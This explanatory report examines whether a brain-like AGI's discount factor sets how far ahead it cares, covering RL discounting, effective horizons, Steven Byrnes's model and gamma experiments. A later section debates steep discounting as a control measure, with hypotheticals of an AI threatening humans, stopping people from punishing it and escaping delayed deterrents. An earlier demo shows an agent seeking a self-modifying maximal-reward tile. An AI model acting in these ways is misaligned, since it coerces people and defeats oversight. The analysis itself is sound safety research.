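# Would a brain-like AGI's discount factor set how far ahead it cares?

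## What are a discount factor, an effective horizon and a brain-like AGI?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. These systems usually give later scores less weight, and a fixed number called the discount factor sets how much less. If engineers build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and decides the way a human brain does, would the discount factor determine how far ahead it cares?

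A person planning a vacation a month ahead might pay for the flight today, spend a free evening comparing hotels and queue to renew her passport. The vacation outweighs the money and effort she spends now, even though it is a month away. In a reinforcement-learning agent, the obvious explanation for this behavior would be a discount factor very close to 1.

### Reward, return and value

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a basic loop in which, at each time step, the agent receives some indication of the state of its surroundings, picks an action and gets back a single number, the *reward*. The reward measures how good that moment is, but the agent has to learn from experience which action would have served it best in the long run.

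What the agent tries to maximize is a sum of rewards over time, the *discounted return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts for 10 if it comes now, 9 if it comes one step later and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. Kaelbling and colleagues write that gamma can be seen as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite.

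Their survey also has a small example of how much the choice of discount factor matters. An agent must choose among three roads. The first gives a reward of 2 per step, starting after two steps. The second gives 10 per step after five steps, and the third gives 11 per step after six. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the roads are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the agent should take the second. At $\gamma = 0.2$, with the same roads and rewards, it should take the first. By the same calculation, the third road becomes better than the second once $\gamma$ passes 10/11, or about 0.91.

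An agent cannot wait until the end of time to find out what its return was, so it learns to estimate it. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how good a situation, action or plan is, counting what it will lead to. The sum above has a convenient property here: the return from now equals the reward now plus gamma times the return from the next step. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* exploits this. After each step it moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus gamma times the new estimate:

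$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

$V(s_t)$ is the estimated value of the situation at time $t$, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how much of the gap each update closes.

Suppose situations A, B and C always follow one another, C brings a reward of 10, every estimate starts at zero, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$. On the first run only C's estimate changes, to 10. On the second run B's becomes 9, and on the third A's becomes 8.1. The reward's effect on the estimates moves back one step per run. If each step lasted a fraction of a second, it would take millions of runs to move back a month, but people can plan vacations without that much repetition.

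Unlike the agent in that example, an agent that uses *model-based planning* imagines the consequences of an action before taking it. It does this with a *world model*, a learned model of how things work. For example, I might foresee that if I book the late flight, I'll miss the last train to the hotel. The agent then picks the action whose imagined consequences score highest. It can score them by adding up imagined rewards, by applying its value function to the situation it imagines reaching, or by combining the two.

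### How far a discounted sum reaches

Gamma does not look like a length of time, but it takes only a line of algebra to turn it into one. Let $S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ be the total weight on all future steps. Multiplying by gamma removes the first term, so $\gamma S = S - 1$, which gives

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

A discounting agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever therefore has the same return as a non-discounting agent that receives 1 per step for $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps and then nothing. This number of steps is the *discount horizon*, a rule of thumb for how far ahead rewards still add much to the sum. Under the survival reading, it is also the number of steps an agent can expect to live if it survives each step with probability $\gamma$.

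The effective horizon is only a rule of thumb, because the weight on future rewards shrinks smoothly with delay, with no cutoff at the horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps, yet a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its undiscounted value.

The horizon in clock time is the number of steps multiplied by the length of a step. If a brain updates its estimates every 0.3 seconds, an illustrative figure, then $\gamma = 0.99$ reaches about 30 seconds. With one-day steps, the same $\gamma$ would reach 100 days, so a discount factor can't be used to judge patience without the step length. A thirty-day month contains 8,640,000 of the 0.3-second steps, so a one-month discount horizon needs $1 - \gamma$ to be about 0.00000012. If the vacation planner's brain used $\gamma = 0.99$ instead, the weight on her first day at the beach would be a decimal point followed by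 about 37,700 zeros, too small for any enjoyment of the beach to make up for.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of idealized learning agents, defines a stricter measure than the rule of thumb, called the *ε-effective horizon*. It is the shortest delay beyond which no more than a fraction ε of the total weight remains. For a constant gamma, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this as $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$, rounded up to a whole step. If ε is 1% and gamma is 0.99, the horizon is 459 steps. When gamma is close to 1, the 1% horizon is about 4.6 times the discount horizon.

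| Gamma | Discount horizon in steps | The same at 0.3 seconds per step | 1% horizon at 0.3 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 | 30 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 50 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| 0.99999988 | about 8.6 million | about 30 days | about 138 days |

Gamma differs by only about 0.0001 between the last two rows, but the effective horizon differs by a factor of several hundred. Tuning a fast-stepping agent's patience over days or months therefore means choosing gamma within that narrow range just below 1.

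Papers define "effective horizon" differently. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses it for the delay at which half the weight is gone, which is 69 steps when gamma is 0.99. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) keeps the version with a tolerance but writes it with the letter η. The same agent's effective horizon might therefore be 69, 100 or 459 steps, depending on the definition. All three numbers describe the weights in the sum, not the agent's behavior.

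Multiplying by gamma at every step is *exponential* discounting. The main alternative is *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward at delay $t$ gets the weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, illustrate the difference with a stranger's offer of 1 million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but many would also choose 1.1 million in 366 days over 1 million in 365. The hyperbolic formula reproduces this with $k = 0.2$ per day: tomorrow's 1.1 million is worth about 917,000 dollars now, less than the million today, while at a year's distance the larger sum is worth about 14,800 dollars and the smaller about 13,500. An exponential discounter never switches, because one extra day multiplies the weight by the same gamma whether it falls tomorrow or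 next year. Hyperbolic weights also shrink much more slowly at long delays. At a delay of 1,000 steps, $\gamma = 0.995$ leaves 0.7% of a reward's weight and $k = 0.01$ leaves 9%. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) points out that hyperbolic weights have no finite sum, so the ε-effective horizon, which depends on a fraction of that sum, is undefined without some cutoff.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

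The discount horizon is how far in the future a reward can be and still have appreciable weight in the training target, the quantity that the value function learns to estimate.

How far an agent can plan is separate from how it discounts future reward. Aslanides's software has one setting for the discount function and another for the *planning horizon*, the number of steps the agent imagines before it acts. In one of his demonstrations, an agent with a planning horizon of six steps searches a grid for a dispenser of reward. The grid also contains a tile that lets the agent modify itself so that everything it perceives brings maximal reward. The tile offers the same reward throughout, but the agent explores normally until the tile is within six steps, because it can't plan further ahead. It then drops the search and heads straight for the tile.

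*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a similar limit in an agent that discounts hyperbolically and plans ten steps ahead. The agent planned to take a small immediate reward for one step, pursue a delayed reward for six steps, and then act for the last three steps as if no further reward were available. The paper attributes those last three moves to the ten-step limit, which was too short for the agent to notice that there was another delayed reward.

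In this report, an agent's *effective horizon* is the delay beyond which outcomes no longer change what it does. Individual papers may use the term differently, but this sense matters most for the question about AGI. We can test for it without knowing how the agent works inside, by changing a distant outcome while keeping nearer ones the same, making sure the agent knows, and seeing whether it acts differently today. If the vacation planner hears that the resort will close the week before she arrives, she stops booking. Her effective horizon is therefore at least a month, whatever her brain's discount factor is, if it has one.

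The effective horizon is a property of the whole agent, so it can depend on the agent's training target, planning depth, knowledge and available options. It can be shorter than the discount horizon. For example, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9999$ will ignore step eleven if it plans only ten steps ahead and its value function has learned nothing useful about what comes after. The disputed case is the reverse, in which an agent with a short discount horizon still acts for the sake of distant outcomes.

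The "time horizons" that evaluators publish for current AI models measure the length of the tasks those models can complete, which is neither a discount factor nor an effective horizon.

### The brain-like AGI in question

A *brain-like AGI* is a hypothetical general AI built on learning and motivation algorithms similar to those of the human brain. It would not need artificial neurons that mimic real ones, and it would not automatically have human tastes or kindness.

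Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Asterisk), has given the most developed account of how a brain-like AGI might work. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series on brain-like AGI safety, he divides the brain into parts that learn their function and parts that have it built in.

The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. Byrnes holds that it "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. It contains the world model, mainly in the cortex. The *steering subsystem* is the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome wires most of it directly. Among other things, it supplies innate reward, which is negative for pain and positive for eating when hungry. On this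 view, much the same learning machinery can produce a human or a squirrel, in part because the human's steering subsystem might reward social status while the squirrel's might reward burying nuts in the fall.

The two subsystems interact through a signal that Byrnes calls *valence*, which indicates whether the current thought or plan is good. A thought with high valence stays in mind and can start to control action, while one with low valence is replaced by another. The learning subsystem, in the striatum, continually predicts this signal. The prediction is called the *valence guess*, and it works roughly like a value function. When the steering subsystem has no evidence of its own, it uses the guess as the valence. When it does have evidence, such as the pain of a stubbed toe, it overrides the guess, and the error trains the learning subsystem to predict better. Nothing innately pleasant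 happens to the vacation planner while she fills in the airline's booking form, but she keeps typing because the valence guess for the thought "I'm going to the beach" is high.

The steering subsystem has no direct access to what such a thought means. Byrnes gives debt, popularity and soy sauce as examples of concepts that exist only in the learned world model, and a vacation in November is surely another. Hardwired circuits can respond to these concepts only through learned predictors, which translate a thought into terms the genome could specify in advance, such as "something sweet is coming".

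In an AGI, programmers, rather than a genome, would specify the reward function. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes's announcement of his revised series, describes a slot in the source code where the programmers could put any reward function they wanted.

All this is Byrnes's hypothesis. He currently believes it but does not claim that neuroscientists have reached a consensus on it. He says many people reject the learning-from-scratch half of it, including the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and most evolutionary psychologists, such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. He thinks the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly would probably accept most of it. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so claims about what one would care about are extrapolations from partly understood brains and much simpler artificial agents.

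Byrnes leaves the discount factor out of his basic model to keep it simple, but says the brain may use some form of time-discounting. If the builders of a brain-like AGI wanted a discount factor, they would most naturally put it in the rule that trains the valence guess. Gamma would then multiply the next guess, as it multiplies the next estimate in TD learning.

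## Why might the discount factor fix how far ahead the agent cares?

Suppose the builders of a brain-like AGI set the discount factor, gamma, to 0.99 in the rule that trains its valence guess. It seems to follow that the AGI will care about the next few hundred steps and hardly at all about anything later, however intelligent it becomes. The mathematics behind this is sound. Training pushes a value function towards discounted values whatever the agent knows, and a planner that adds up discounted rewards reaches the same values.

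### What training converges to

If an agent always makes the best choice, its values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which owes its name to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next. The value of a situation is the best available total of reward now plus gamma times the average value of the next situation. When gamma is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation, even though it defines value in terms of value.

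To see why, take any two complete sets of estimates, $V$ and $U$, and put each through the right-hand side. Write $T$ for that operation. For any given action the rewards are the same in both cases and cancel, which leaves only the gap between the next-step estimates, multiplied by gamma:

$$\max_s |TV(s) - TU(s)| \;\le\; \gamma \, \max_s |V(s) - U(s)|$$

Each round shrinks the largest difference between two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its former size, so after enough rounds the starting point barely matters. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation becomes $V = 1 + 0.9V$, so the value is 10. An estimate that starts at 0 rises through 1, 1.9 and 2.71 towards 10, and one that starts at 1,000 falls through 901, 811.9 and 731.7, also towards 10.

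TD learning also aims at discounted values, but it uses sampled experience instead of the known probabilities in the Bellman equation. In the textbook case, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each situation, visits every situation repeatedly, and gradually lowers its learning rate. Its estimates then converge to the discounted value of behaving as it does. A neural network that groups similar situations together may settle on different values, but its training target still includes gamma.

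The agent's knowledge of the future doesn't change this. Knowledge can change which situation the agent thinks it is in and which situations it expects next, but the rule still multiplies by gamma at every step. Suppose an agent is certain that a reward of 1,000 will arrive in 1,000 steps, and it starts out rating every situation along the way at 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a learning rate of 1, the first run through the sequence lowers each estimate to its target of 990. The second run takes another 1% off the estimates that are more than one step from the reward, and so on. After a thousand runs, the estimate at the start has dropped to 0.04, even though the agent is still certain that the reward will arrive.

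### A planner with a perfect world model

Perhaps an agent with a good enough world model could skip this slow training, look directly at the distant outcome and act on it.

It could look, but if it scores what it sees in the usual way, the discount comes along. A planner that imagines $H$ steps and leaves the rest to its value function scores a plan like this:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \hat r_k \;+\; \gamma^H V(\hat s_H)$$

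The hats mark imagined quantities. Let the only reward ahead be $R$, at a delay of $D$ steps, beyond the point where imagination stops. Every imagined reward is then zero, and a correctly trained value function rates the last imagined situation at $\gamma^{D-H}R$, because $D-H$ steps remain. The score is

$$\gamma^H \cdot \gamma^{D-H} R = \gamma^D R$$

and $H$ has dropped out. If the planner looks further, so that $D$ falls inside the imagined stretch, the reward shows up in the sum with the weight $\gamma^D$ and the score is again $\gamma^D R$. Deeper planning moves the discount from the value function into the sum without reducing it.

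Now give this planner a choice between 1 unit of reward now and 1,000 units in 1,000 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The later reward is worth

$$1000 \times 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.04$$

so the agent takes the 1. Planning 400 steps ahead doesn't help. At that point the value function rates the remaining wait at about 2.4, but the 400 imagined steps multiply this by 0.018, and the product is 0.04 again. The agent has made no mistake about the world. Its model contains the larger reward, with the right size and the right date, and the agent still declines it.

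The two rewards break even when $1000 \times 0.99^D = 1$, which gives

$$D = \frac{\ln 1000}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 687 \text{ steps}$$

Making the later reward bigger pushes this point back only slowly. Doubling it to 2,000 adds 69 steps, and multiplying it by ten adds 229. The reward would have to exceed about 23,000 to be worth waiting 1,000 steps for. A small change in gamma has a much larger effect, since at 0.9932 the original 1,000 units would be worth that wait. This is why gamma looks like the setting that matters. Greater intelligence improves the agent's forecasts of $R$ and $D$, and may help it find plans with a larger $R$, but an exponential penalty on delay soon outweighs these gains.

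The argument assumes that the planner scores a plan by its discounted sum of rewards, and that the reward arrives when the outcome does. The first assumption would fail if the agent judged imagined plans some other way, and the second would fail if its reward already reflected distant consequences. But both are ordinary design choices for a standard reinforcement-learning agent.

### What happens when researchers vary gamma

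In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) describe two small decision problems in which the best choice depends only on the discount factor, gamma. They calculated the values from known rewards without running an agent, so the results describe what any discounted planner with perfect foresight would do.

In the "trap-jackpot" fork, the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the right branch gives 200 after four steps. The discounted value of the right branch is $200\gamma^4$, which is 5.12 at $\gamma = 0.4$, 12.5 at 0.5 and 131 at 0.9. Samiei and colleagues put the switch from left to right at 0.5, but the two branches have equal value at about 0.47.

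In their "hazard" fork, the left branch again gives a reward of 10 at once, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. The right branch is worth more only when gamma lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent doesn't value the 50 enough to wait for it. Above it, the agent weighs the later loss heavily enough to choose left. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent counts the gain as 25 and the loss as 12.5, for a total of 12.5, so it chooses the right branch even though it foresees the loss.

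*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) reports an experiment with planners that were actually run. The agents make noisy observations of a hidden fact, each of which lowers their reward, and then commit to an answer. In a task called Diagnosis, the agent has to identify one of four conditions. Each test is right 80% of the time and subtracts 1 from the reward, while a correct answer adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 50. In Bandit, the agent picks one of four options. An inspection subtracts 0.5, the right option adds 10 and a wrong one adds 1. A third task, Tiger, has only two possible states and one kind of observation.

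The study compares two planners. One counts only reward. The other minimizes *expected free energy*, a quantity from a theory of perception and action called active inference. In these tasks this amounts to adding a bonus for how much the agent expects an observation to reduce its uncertainty. The value of observing is then

$$V(\text{observe}) = -c + I + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a V(a, b')\big]$$

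where $c$ is the cost of the observation, $I$ is the information bonus and $b'$ is what the agent will believe afterwards. The bonus for the present observation escapes the discount, but gamma multiplies everything that comes after it, including later bonuses.

Cooper and Velasquez ran both planners for 500 episodes at each of four values of gamma. The table gives the average number of observations before the agent committed, followed by how often it was right.

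| Gamma | Bandit, with information bonus | Bandit, reward only | Diagnosis, with information bonus | Diagnosis, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1, 59% | 2.1, 64% | 5.8, 86% | 5.9, 88% |
| 0.95 | 2.1, 60% | 2.1, 63% | 6.1, 89% | 6.0, 88% |
| 0.99 | 5.0, 86% | 2.4, 64% | 9.9, 97% | 5.8, 90% |
| 1.00 | 5.2, 86% | 3.5, 70% | 9.7, 97% | 5.8, 90% |

When the discount factor rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the planner with the information bonus goes from about two inspections to five on Bandit, and its success rate rises by 25 percentage points. Cooper and Velasquez describe both planners as "effectively myopic" on these two tasks at 0.9 and 0.95. This is good evidence that the discount factor sets how far ahead the agent cares, because the main experiments gave the agents a correct model of their surroundings, and more discounting made the agent guess even though it knew how to find out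 more.

This evidence has limits. On Diagnosis, only the planner with the bonus changed its behavior with gamma; the reward-only planner ran about six tests at every gamma. On Tiger, both planners were right at least 99% of the time at every gamma. The paper's main text describes performance as robust across all four gammas, which is fair for Tiger but wrong for Bandit. The tasks are also short, and in the main experiments the planners looked two steps ahead on Bandit and three on Diagnosis, so the sweep tests patience over only a few steps.

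Gamma probably makes the agent myopic in Bandit by reducing the value of delayed rewards. Postponing a reward of 10 by one step loses the agent 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.5 at 0.95 and 0.1 at 0.99. With the inspection fee of 0.5, the total loss from one more look is 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6. The planner stops looking when this loss is too large, even though the reward is well inside its discount horizon. Cooper and Velasquez instead explain the myopia by saying that discounting cuts the effective horizon to less than the number of observations the agent needs. This doesn't fit Bandit very well, because at $\gamma = 0.95$ the discount horizon is 20 steps and the agent needs only about five inspections.

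Samiei and colleagues also trained agents to move around a grid, at ten gammas with discount horizons from 2 steps to infinity. These agents had no world model and learned their values purely from experience, so the results bear on training, not planning. When the task was to collect 40 items in two tight clusters, a discount horizon of 16 steps worked best. When the items were more widely scattered, the best horizon rose to 32. In a set of four rooms with a large reward that vanished after 2,116 steps, it was 128. The best gamma depended on how far apart the rewards were, as one would expect if gamma controls how far ahead the agent cares.

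But an agent can do well at a long task without caring far ahead. The collecting task allowed up to 5,000 steps, and agents with a 16-step discount horizon did best at it. They didn't need to care about an item hundreds of steps away, because there was usually another one close by. Someone who saw only their total might think they cared about much more distant rewards than they did.

### Gamma as a rate of exchange

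So far, gamma has acted almost like a limit on how far ahead the agent looks. Strictly, it sets how much a later reward is worth relative to the same reward now, and the difference matters when the agent has no competing reward to pursue.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe an alternative with an actual cutoff, the *finite-horizon* model, in which the agent adds up its rewards over the next $h$ steps at full weight and ignores the rest. On their three roads, where larger rewards take longer to reach, a five-step cutoff gives values of 6, 0 and 0, while discounting with $\gamma = 0.2$ gives 0.1, 0.004 and 0.0009. Both agents take the first road. If that road is closed, the agent with the cutoff has no reason to prefer either of the others. The discounter takes the second road because 0.004 is more than 0.0009, and its preference is as definite as if the values were 4,000 and 900.

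Chess is a similar example on a longer scale. Suppose an agent receives 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss, and discounts by 0.9 per move. Its discount horizon is only ten moves, and a win in five moves is worth 0.59 while a win in fifty is worth 0.005. Yet every line of play that doesn't lead to a win is worth 0, so if the agent can foresee the distant win, it will play towards it from the first move. Discounting makes the agent prefer a quick win to a slow one. Real chess programs commonly have the same preference, and will choose mate in twenty moves over mate in a hundred.

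Chess programs can also be shortsighted because they search only a limited number of moves ahead. For example, a program may rush to promote a pawn because it never searched the branches where waiting is better. A faster computer would fix this, but it would not change an agent's discount factor.

A lone distant reward can guide choice only while the agent can tell its value from zero. If the chess player's estimates are off by about 0.01, a win 44 moves away is worth less than the error, and the agent can't reliably tell a winning line from a drawn one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens at 459 moves. These distances come from the formula for the ε-effective horizon, with the size of the error in place of ε. Error therefore turns smooth discounting into something like a cutoff, whose position depends on the agent's precision as well as on gamma.

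Even a perfect planner has to store the weights it gives to future rewards, and the smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format is about $5 \times 10^{-324}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward's weight falls below that after roughly 74,000 steps, or a little over six hours at 0.3 seconds per step. Engineers could avoid this by storing logarithms, but in a network of noisy neurons a distant reward would become undetectable much sooner than in a computer.

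Chess also suits an agent with a low gamma unusually well, because it offers no competing rewards. Outside games, almost every plan requires effort or some other sacrifice now. A discounter will give up at most $\gamma^D R$ today for a reward $R$ at delay $D$. For the 1,000 units in 1,000 steps, that is 0.04 units. If getting started takes more effort than that, the agent won't start, even with no rival reward. The vacation planner has to type in her passport number, and a steep discounter in her place would give up at that step. The exception for lone rewards is therefore narrow, and the view that gamma limits how far ahead an agent cares still holds in most practical situations.

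### Building in a steep discount rate

If gamma does govern how much an agent will sacrifice for the future, it could serve as a safety measure. A participant in an online debate about the ethics of discounting proposed that people hard-wire a steep discount rate into any AI they build. The participant argued that an AI that barely discounts is hard to control through market incentives, because it will accept almost any loss today for a large enough advantage later. An impatient AI, on this argument, has little interest in investing, so it should spend what it earns and keep coming back to trade.

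An example from the same debate shows how discounting affects investment. A go player in a coffee shop plays three games an hour and wins 60% of them, gaining 1 unit for each win and losing 1 for each loss. He can give up 50 units for a week of lessons that will turn 1% of his losses into wins forever. If he plays 40 hours a week (a figure assumed here), he makes 24 units a week, so he gives up 74 units by taking the lessons and missing a week of play. After that, he makes an extra 0.96 units a week. The lessons are worth taking only if his weekly gamma is above about 0.987. A player with a gamma of 0.95 will never take them, although he would recover the 74 units in about a year and a half.

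The example also shows why builders can't just leave gamma out. With no discounting and an endless career, every lesson brings an infinite gain for a finite loss, so the player studies forever and never plays another game. The average-reward criterion in Kaelbling and colleagues' survey avoids infinite sums by ranking behavior by its long-run reward per step, but it gives no weight to rewards in any finite opening period.

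The proposal would set different discount rates for different things instead of one low gamma for everything. The AI would discount human welfare at the same rate humans do. If it discounted their welfare faster, it could credibly threaten them with a terrible future that it didn't mind. If it discounted more slowly, it could threaten to make them wait. The low gamma would apply to rewards that only humans can supply, such as praise, so that the AI would not annoy people now in a long campaign to collect more praise later.

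Critics in the debate replied that a machine that outcompetes people will soon hold everything they could bargain with, whatever its discount rate, and that one that dislikes punishment may find a way to stop people from punishing it. Another worry was that an impatient agent would leave almost the whole future to anyone more patient. At a discount rate of just 1% a year, everything after the next 10,000 years carries about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ of the total weight. The proposer accepted this and treated it as a reason to make AIs impatient. That works only if every builder does it, since a single patient AI would face no competition for the long-run future.

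Steep discounting may also weaken delayed deterrents, because it shrinks distant penalties as much as distant prizes. If an AI discounts too steeply to scheme for a payoff next year, a punishment next year won't deter it either. Overseers would have to catch misbehavior and respond within a few discount horizons, which for an agent with 0.3-second steps and $\gamma = 0.99$ means a couple of minutes.

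The plan also assumes that when the AI acts, it discounts the future at the rate its builders wrote into it. This is a theorem for the discounted planner above, but the theorem applies to a brain-like AGI only if the AGI chooses its plans in the same way.

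## How could judging an imagined plan get round the discount factor?

People don't seem to choose plans by adding up discounted rewards. The vacation planner renews her passport without having taken millions of earlier vacations, and the trip appeals to her even though a month of meals, chores and sleep comes first. Much of Byrnes's account of how a brain could do this explains how it learns about delayed rewards from very few examples, but that gives only limited protection against a discount factor. The way the brain judges a plan after imagining where it leads gives stronger protection.

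### How a short-term predictor learns to look far ahead

The basic component of Byrnes's circuit is a *short-term predictor*, which learns to predict what some signal in the brain will be a moment from now (0.3 seconds, in his example). Its input, the *context*, can include anything going on in the brain, such as the current thought. After each prediction, it receives the signal's actual value and adjusts to reduce the error.

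Byrnes introduces the circuit with a toy example about digestive enzymes. An animal digests faster if it starts making enzymes before the food arrives. Most of the time, hardwired circuitry in the steering subsystem sets enzyme production to the amount the predictor outputs, and sends that same amount back to the predictor as the correct answer. Byrnes calls this *defer-to-predictor mode*. If the animal is eating and short of enzymes, or has been making them for a long time without eating, the circuitry switches to *override mode*, in which it sets the amount itself and sends that amount back as the correct answer.

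Write $V(c_t)$ for the predictor's guess in context $c_t$, and $R_t$ for the figure that the steering subsystem imposes in an override. The training target is then

$$\text{target}_t = \begin{cases} R_t & \text{in override mode} \\ V(c_{t+1}) & \text{in defer-to-predictor mode} \end{cases}$$

In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor learns from its own next guess. It updates only when the guess changes, moving the earlier guess towards the later one. TD learning also corrects each estimate with the next, but this predictor does so without a discount factor. Once learning settles, each guess equals the next override, or the average override if that is uncertain, however long the wait.

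Several readers of Byrnes's account wondered why a predictor that looks only 0.3 seconds ahead doesn't wait until 0.3 seconds before the meal to start making enzymes. Byrnes answers that the predictor's guess depends only on the context. Suppose the context stays the same for five minutes, and then an override shows that the guess was too low. Learning raises the guess for that context. Next time, the guess will be higher four minutes before the override as well as 0.3 seconds before it, because the predictor does the same calculation on the same input at both moments.

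Byrnes finds a possible real-life case in a story by David Burns, who writes about exposure therapy. As a high-school student afraid of heights, Burns stood at the top of a 12-foot ladder until his fear suddenly vanished, after about 15 minutes of terror. It didn't come back. On Byrnes's reading, the view from the ladder never changed, so the predictor kept producing fear and the steering subsystem kept accepting it. He thinks some hardwired circuit eventually overrode the fear because nothing was happening, and the predictor learned from the override. One anecdote can't establish that such a circuit exists, and Byrnes says he has only run through the algorithm in his head, without simulating it. But the story illustrates how long a guess could sustain itself with no outside evidence.

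The same circuit, applied to valence, produces the valence guess. In Byrnes's example, a person feels cold and thinks of a cozy sweater upstairs. Getting it takes 30 seconds, and nothing pleasant happens on the way. The steering subsystem stays in defer-to-predictor mode, so the positive valence guess keeps the person walking. When the sweater is on, its warmth and softness trigger a positive override. After some experience of this kind, the thought of the sweater immediately produces a positive guess.

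### Concepts that last as long as the plan

On the stairs, the view changes with every step, but the idea "I'm going to put on my sweater" stays the same. Byrnes uses such *temporally extended concepts* to explain fast learning. His other example is "I'm getting lunch", which is active when a person boards the bus to the restaurant and still active ten minutes later when she bites into the sandwich. If the bite triggers an override, learning attaches the result to everything in the context, including the lunch concept. A single lunch can be enough to change her guess the next time she boards the bus with lunch in mind.

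TD learning normally needs a great deal of repetition, but Byrnes explains how it can be reconciled with planning a vacation a month ahead. If the thought "I'm going on vacation" is active both when someone books the trip and when they're at the beach, the value doesn't have to pass through the steps in between.

A month-long plan poses a further difficulty because nobody thinks about a vacation continuously. The planner eats, works and stubs her toe in the meantime, and each of these brings overrides that have nothing to do with the trip. Byrnes handles such interruptions by changing the learning rate. In his example, someone doing math homework is deciding whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation when a phone alarm reminds him of an appointment. The appointment may be good or bad news, but it has no bearing on whether to take the square root. It would be best to skip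 the update at that moment, which means briefly setting the learning rate to zero. Byrnes calls the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages", and thinks something like it is necessary to explain how people put a plan aside and pick it up again later.

These outages keep the planner's lunch from overwriting her valence guess for the beach. Without them, a guess that predicts the next override would have trouble accounting for anything after the next meal.

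### Switch or summation?

Byrnes's circuit also differs from textbook reinforcement learning in that its value function estimates only the next override, rather than the discounted sum of all future rewards. He calls the textbook version *summation* and his own *switch*, because the steering subsystem switches between accepting the value function's guess and replacing it.

Summation and the switch often agree. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, receives a single reward per game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the sum of future rewards is the same as the next reward. The two methods differ only in how they describe the other moves. Summation treats them as bringing a reward of zero, while the switch treats them as bringing no reward at all, so the guess is used.

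Summation and the switch give different results when rewards arrive in a stream. Byrnes thinks brains are much closer to the switch, and his main evidence is his experience of stubbing his toe. Sometimes it hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but he doesn't regard the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he couldn't say which it had been. Summation with little discounting would count the longer pain double, whereas duration makes no difference under the switch. Byrnes also points to the *peak-end rule*, a finding in psychology that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end.

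This is weaker evidence for the switch than it looks. Byrnes notes that summation could produce the same result with a more complicated reward function, one that depends on the current value estimate. Steep discounting is a simpler alternative. With steps of 0.3 seconds and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted totals for 20 and 40 seconds of steady pain differ by less than 0.1%, because almost all the weight falls on the first few seconds. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the longer pain counts about 1.5 times as much. So the toe example fits both a switch and a summation circuit with a very short discount horizon. The peak-end rule also fits the switch imperfectly, because the switch trains the guess before an episode towards the first override, which may be neither the peak nor the end.

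Byrnes argues that planning doesn't require summing rewards over time. He agrees that textbook agents need the sum to take distant rewards into account at all, but adds, "so much the worse for textbook RL!" He imagines a tasty jelly bean that would cause a monster to bite off his arm tomorrow if he ate it. He wouldn't eat it, he says, because he would be explicitly thinking ahead to tomorrow, which makes the plan seem bad.

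A discounted sum handles this case badly. A day contains 288,000 steps of 0.3 seconds, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the weight on the monster is about $10^{-1257}$, and the agent eats the jelly bean. But the switch doesn't obviously do better. The next override after eating is the sweet taste, so the agent would still eat the jelly bean if its guess predicted only the next override.

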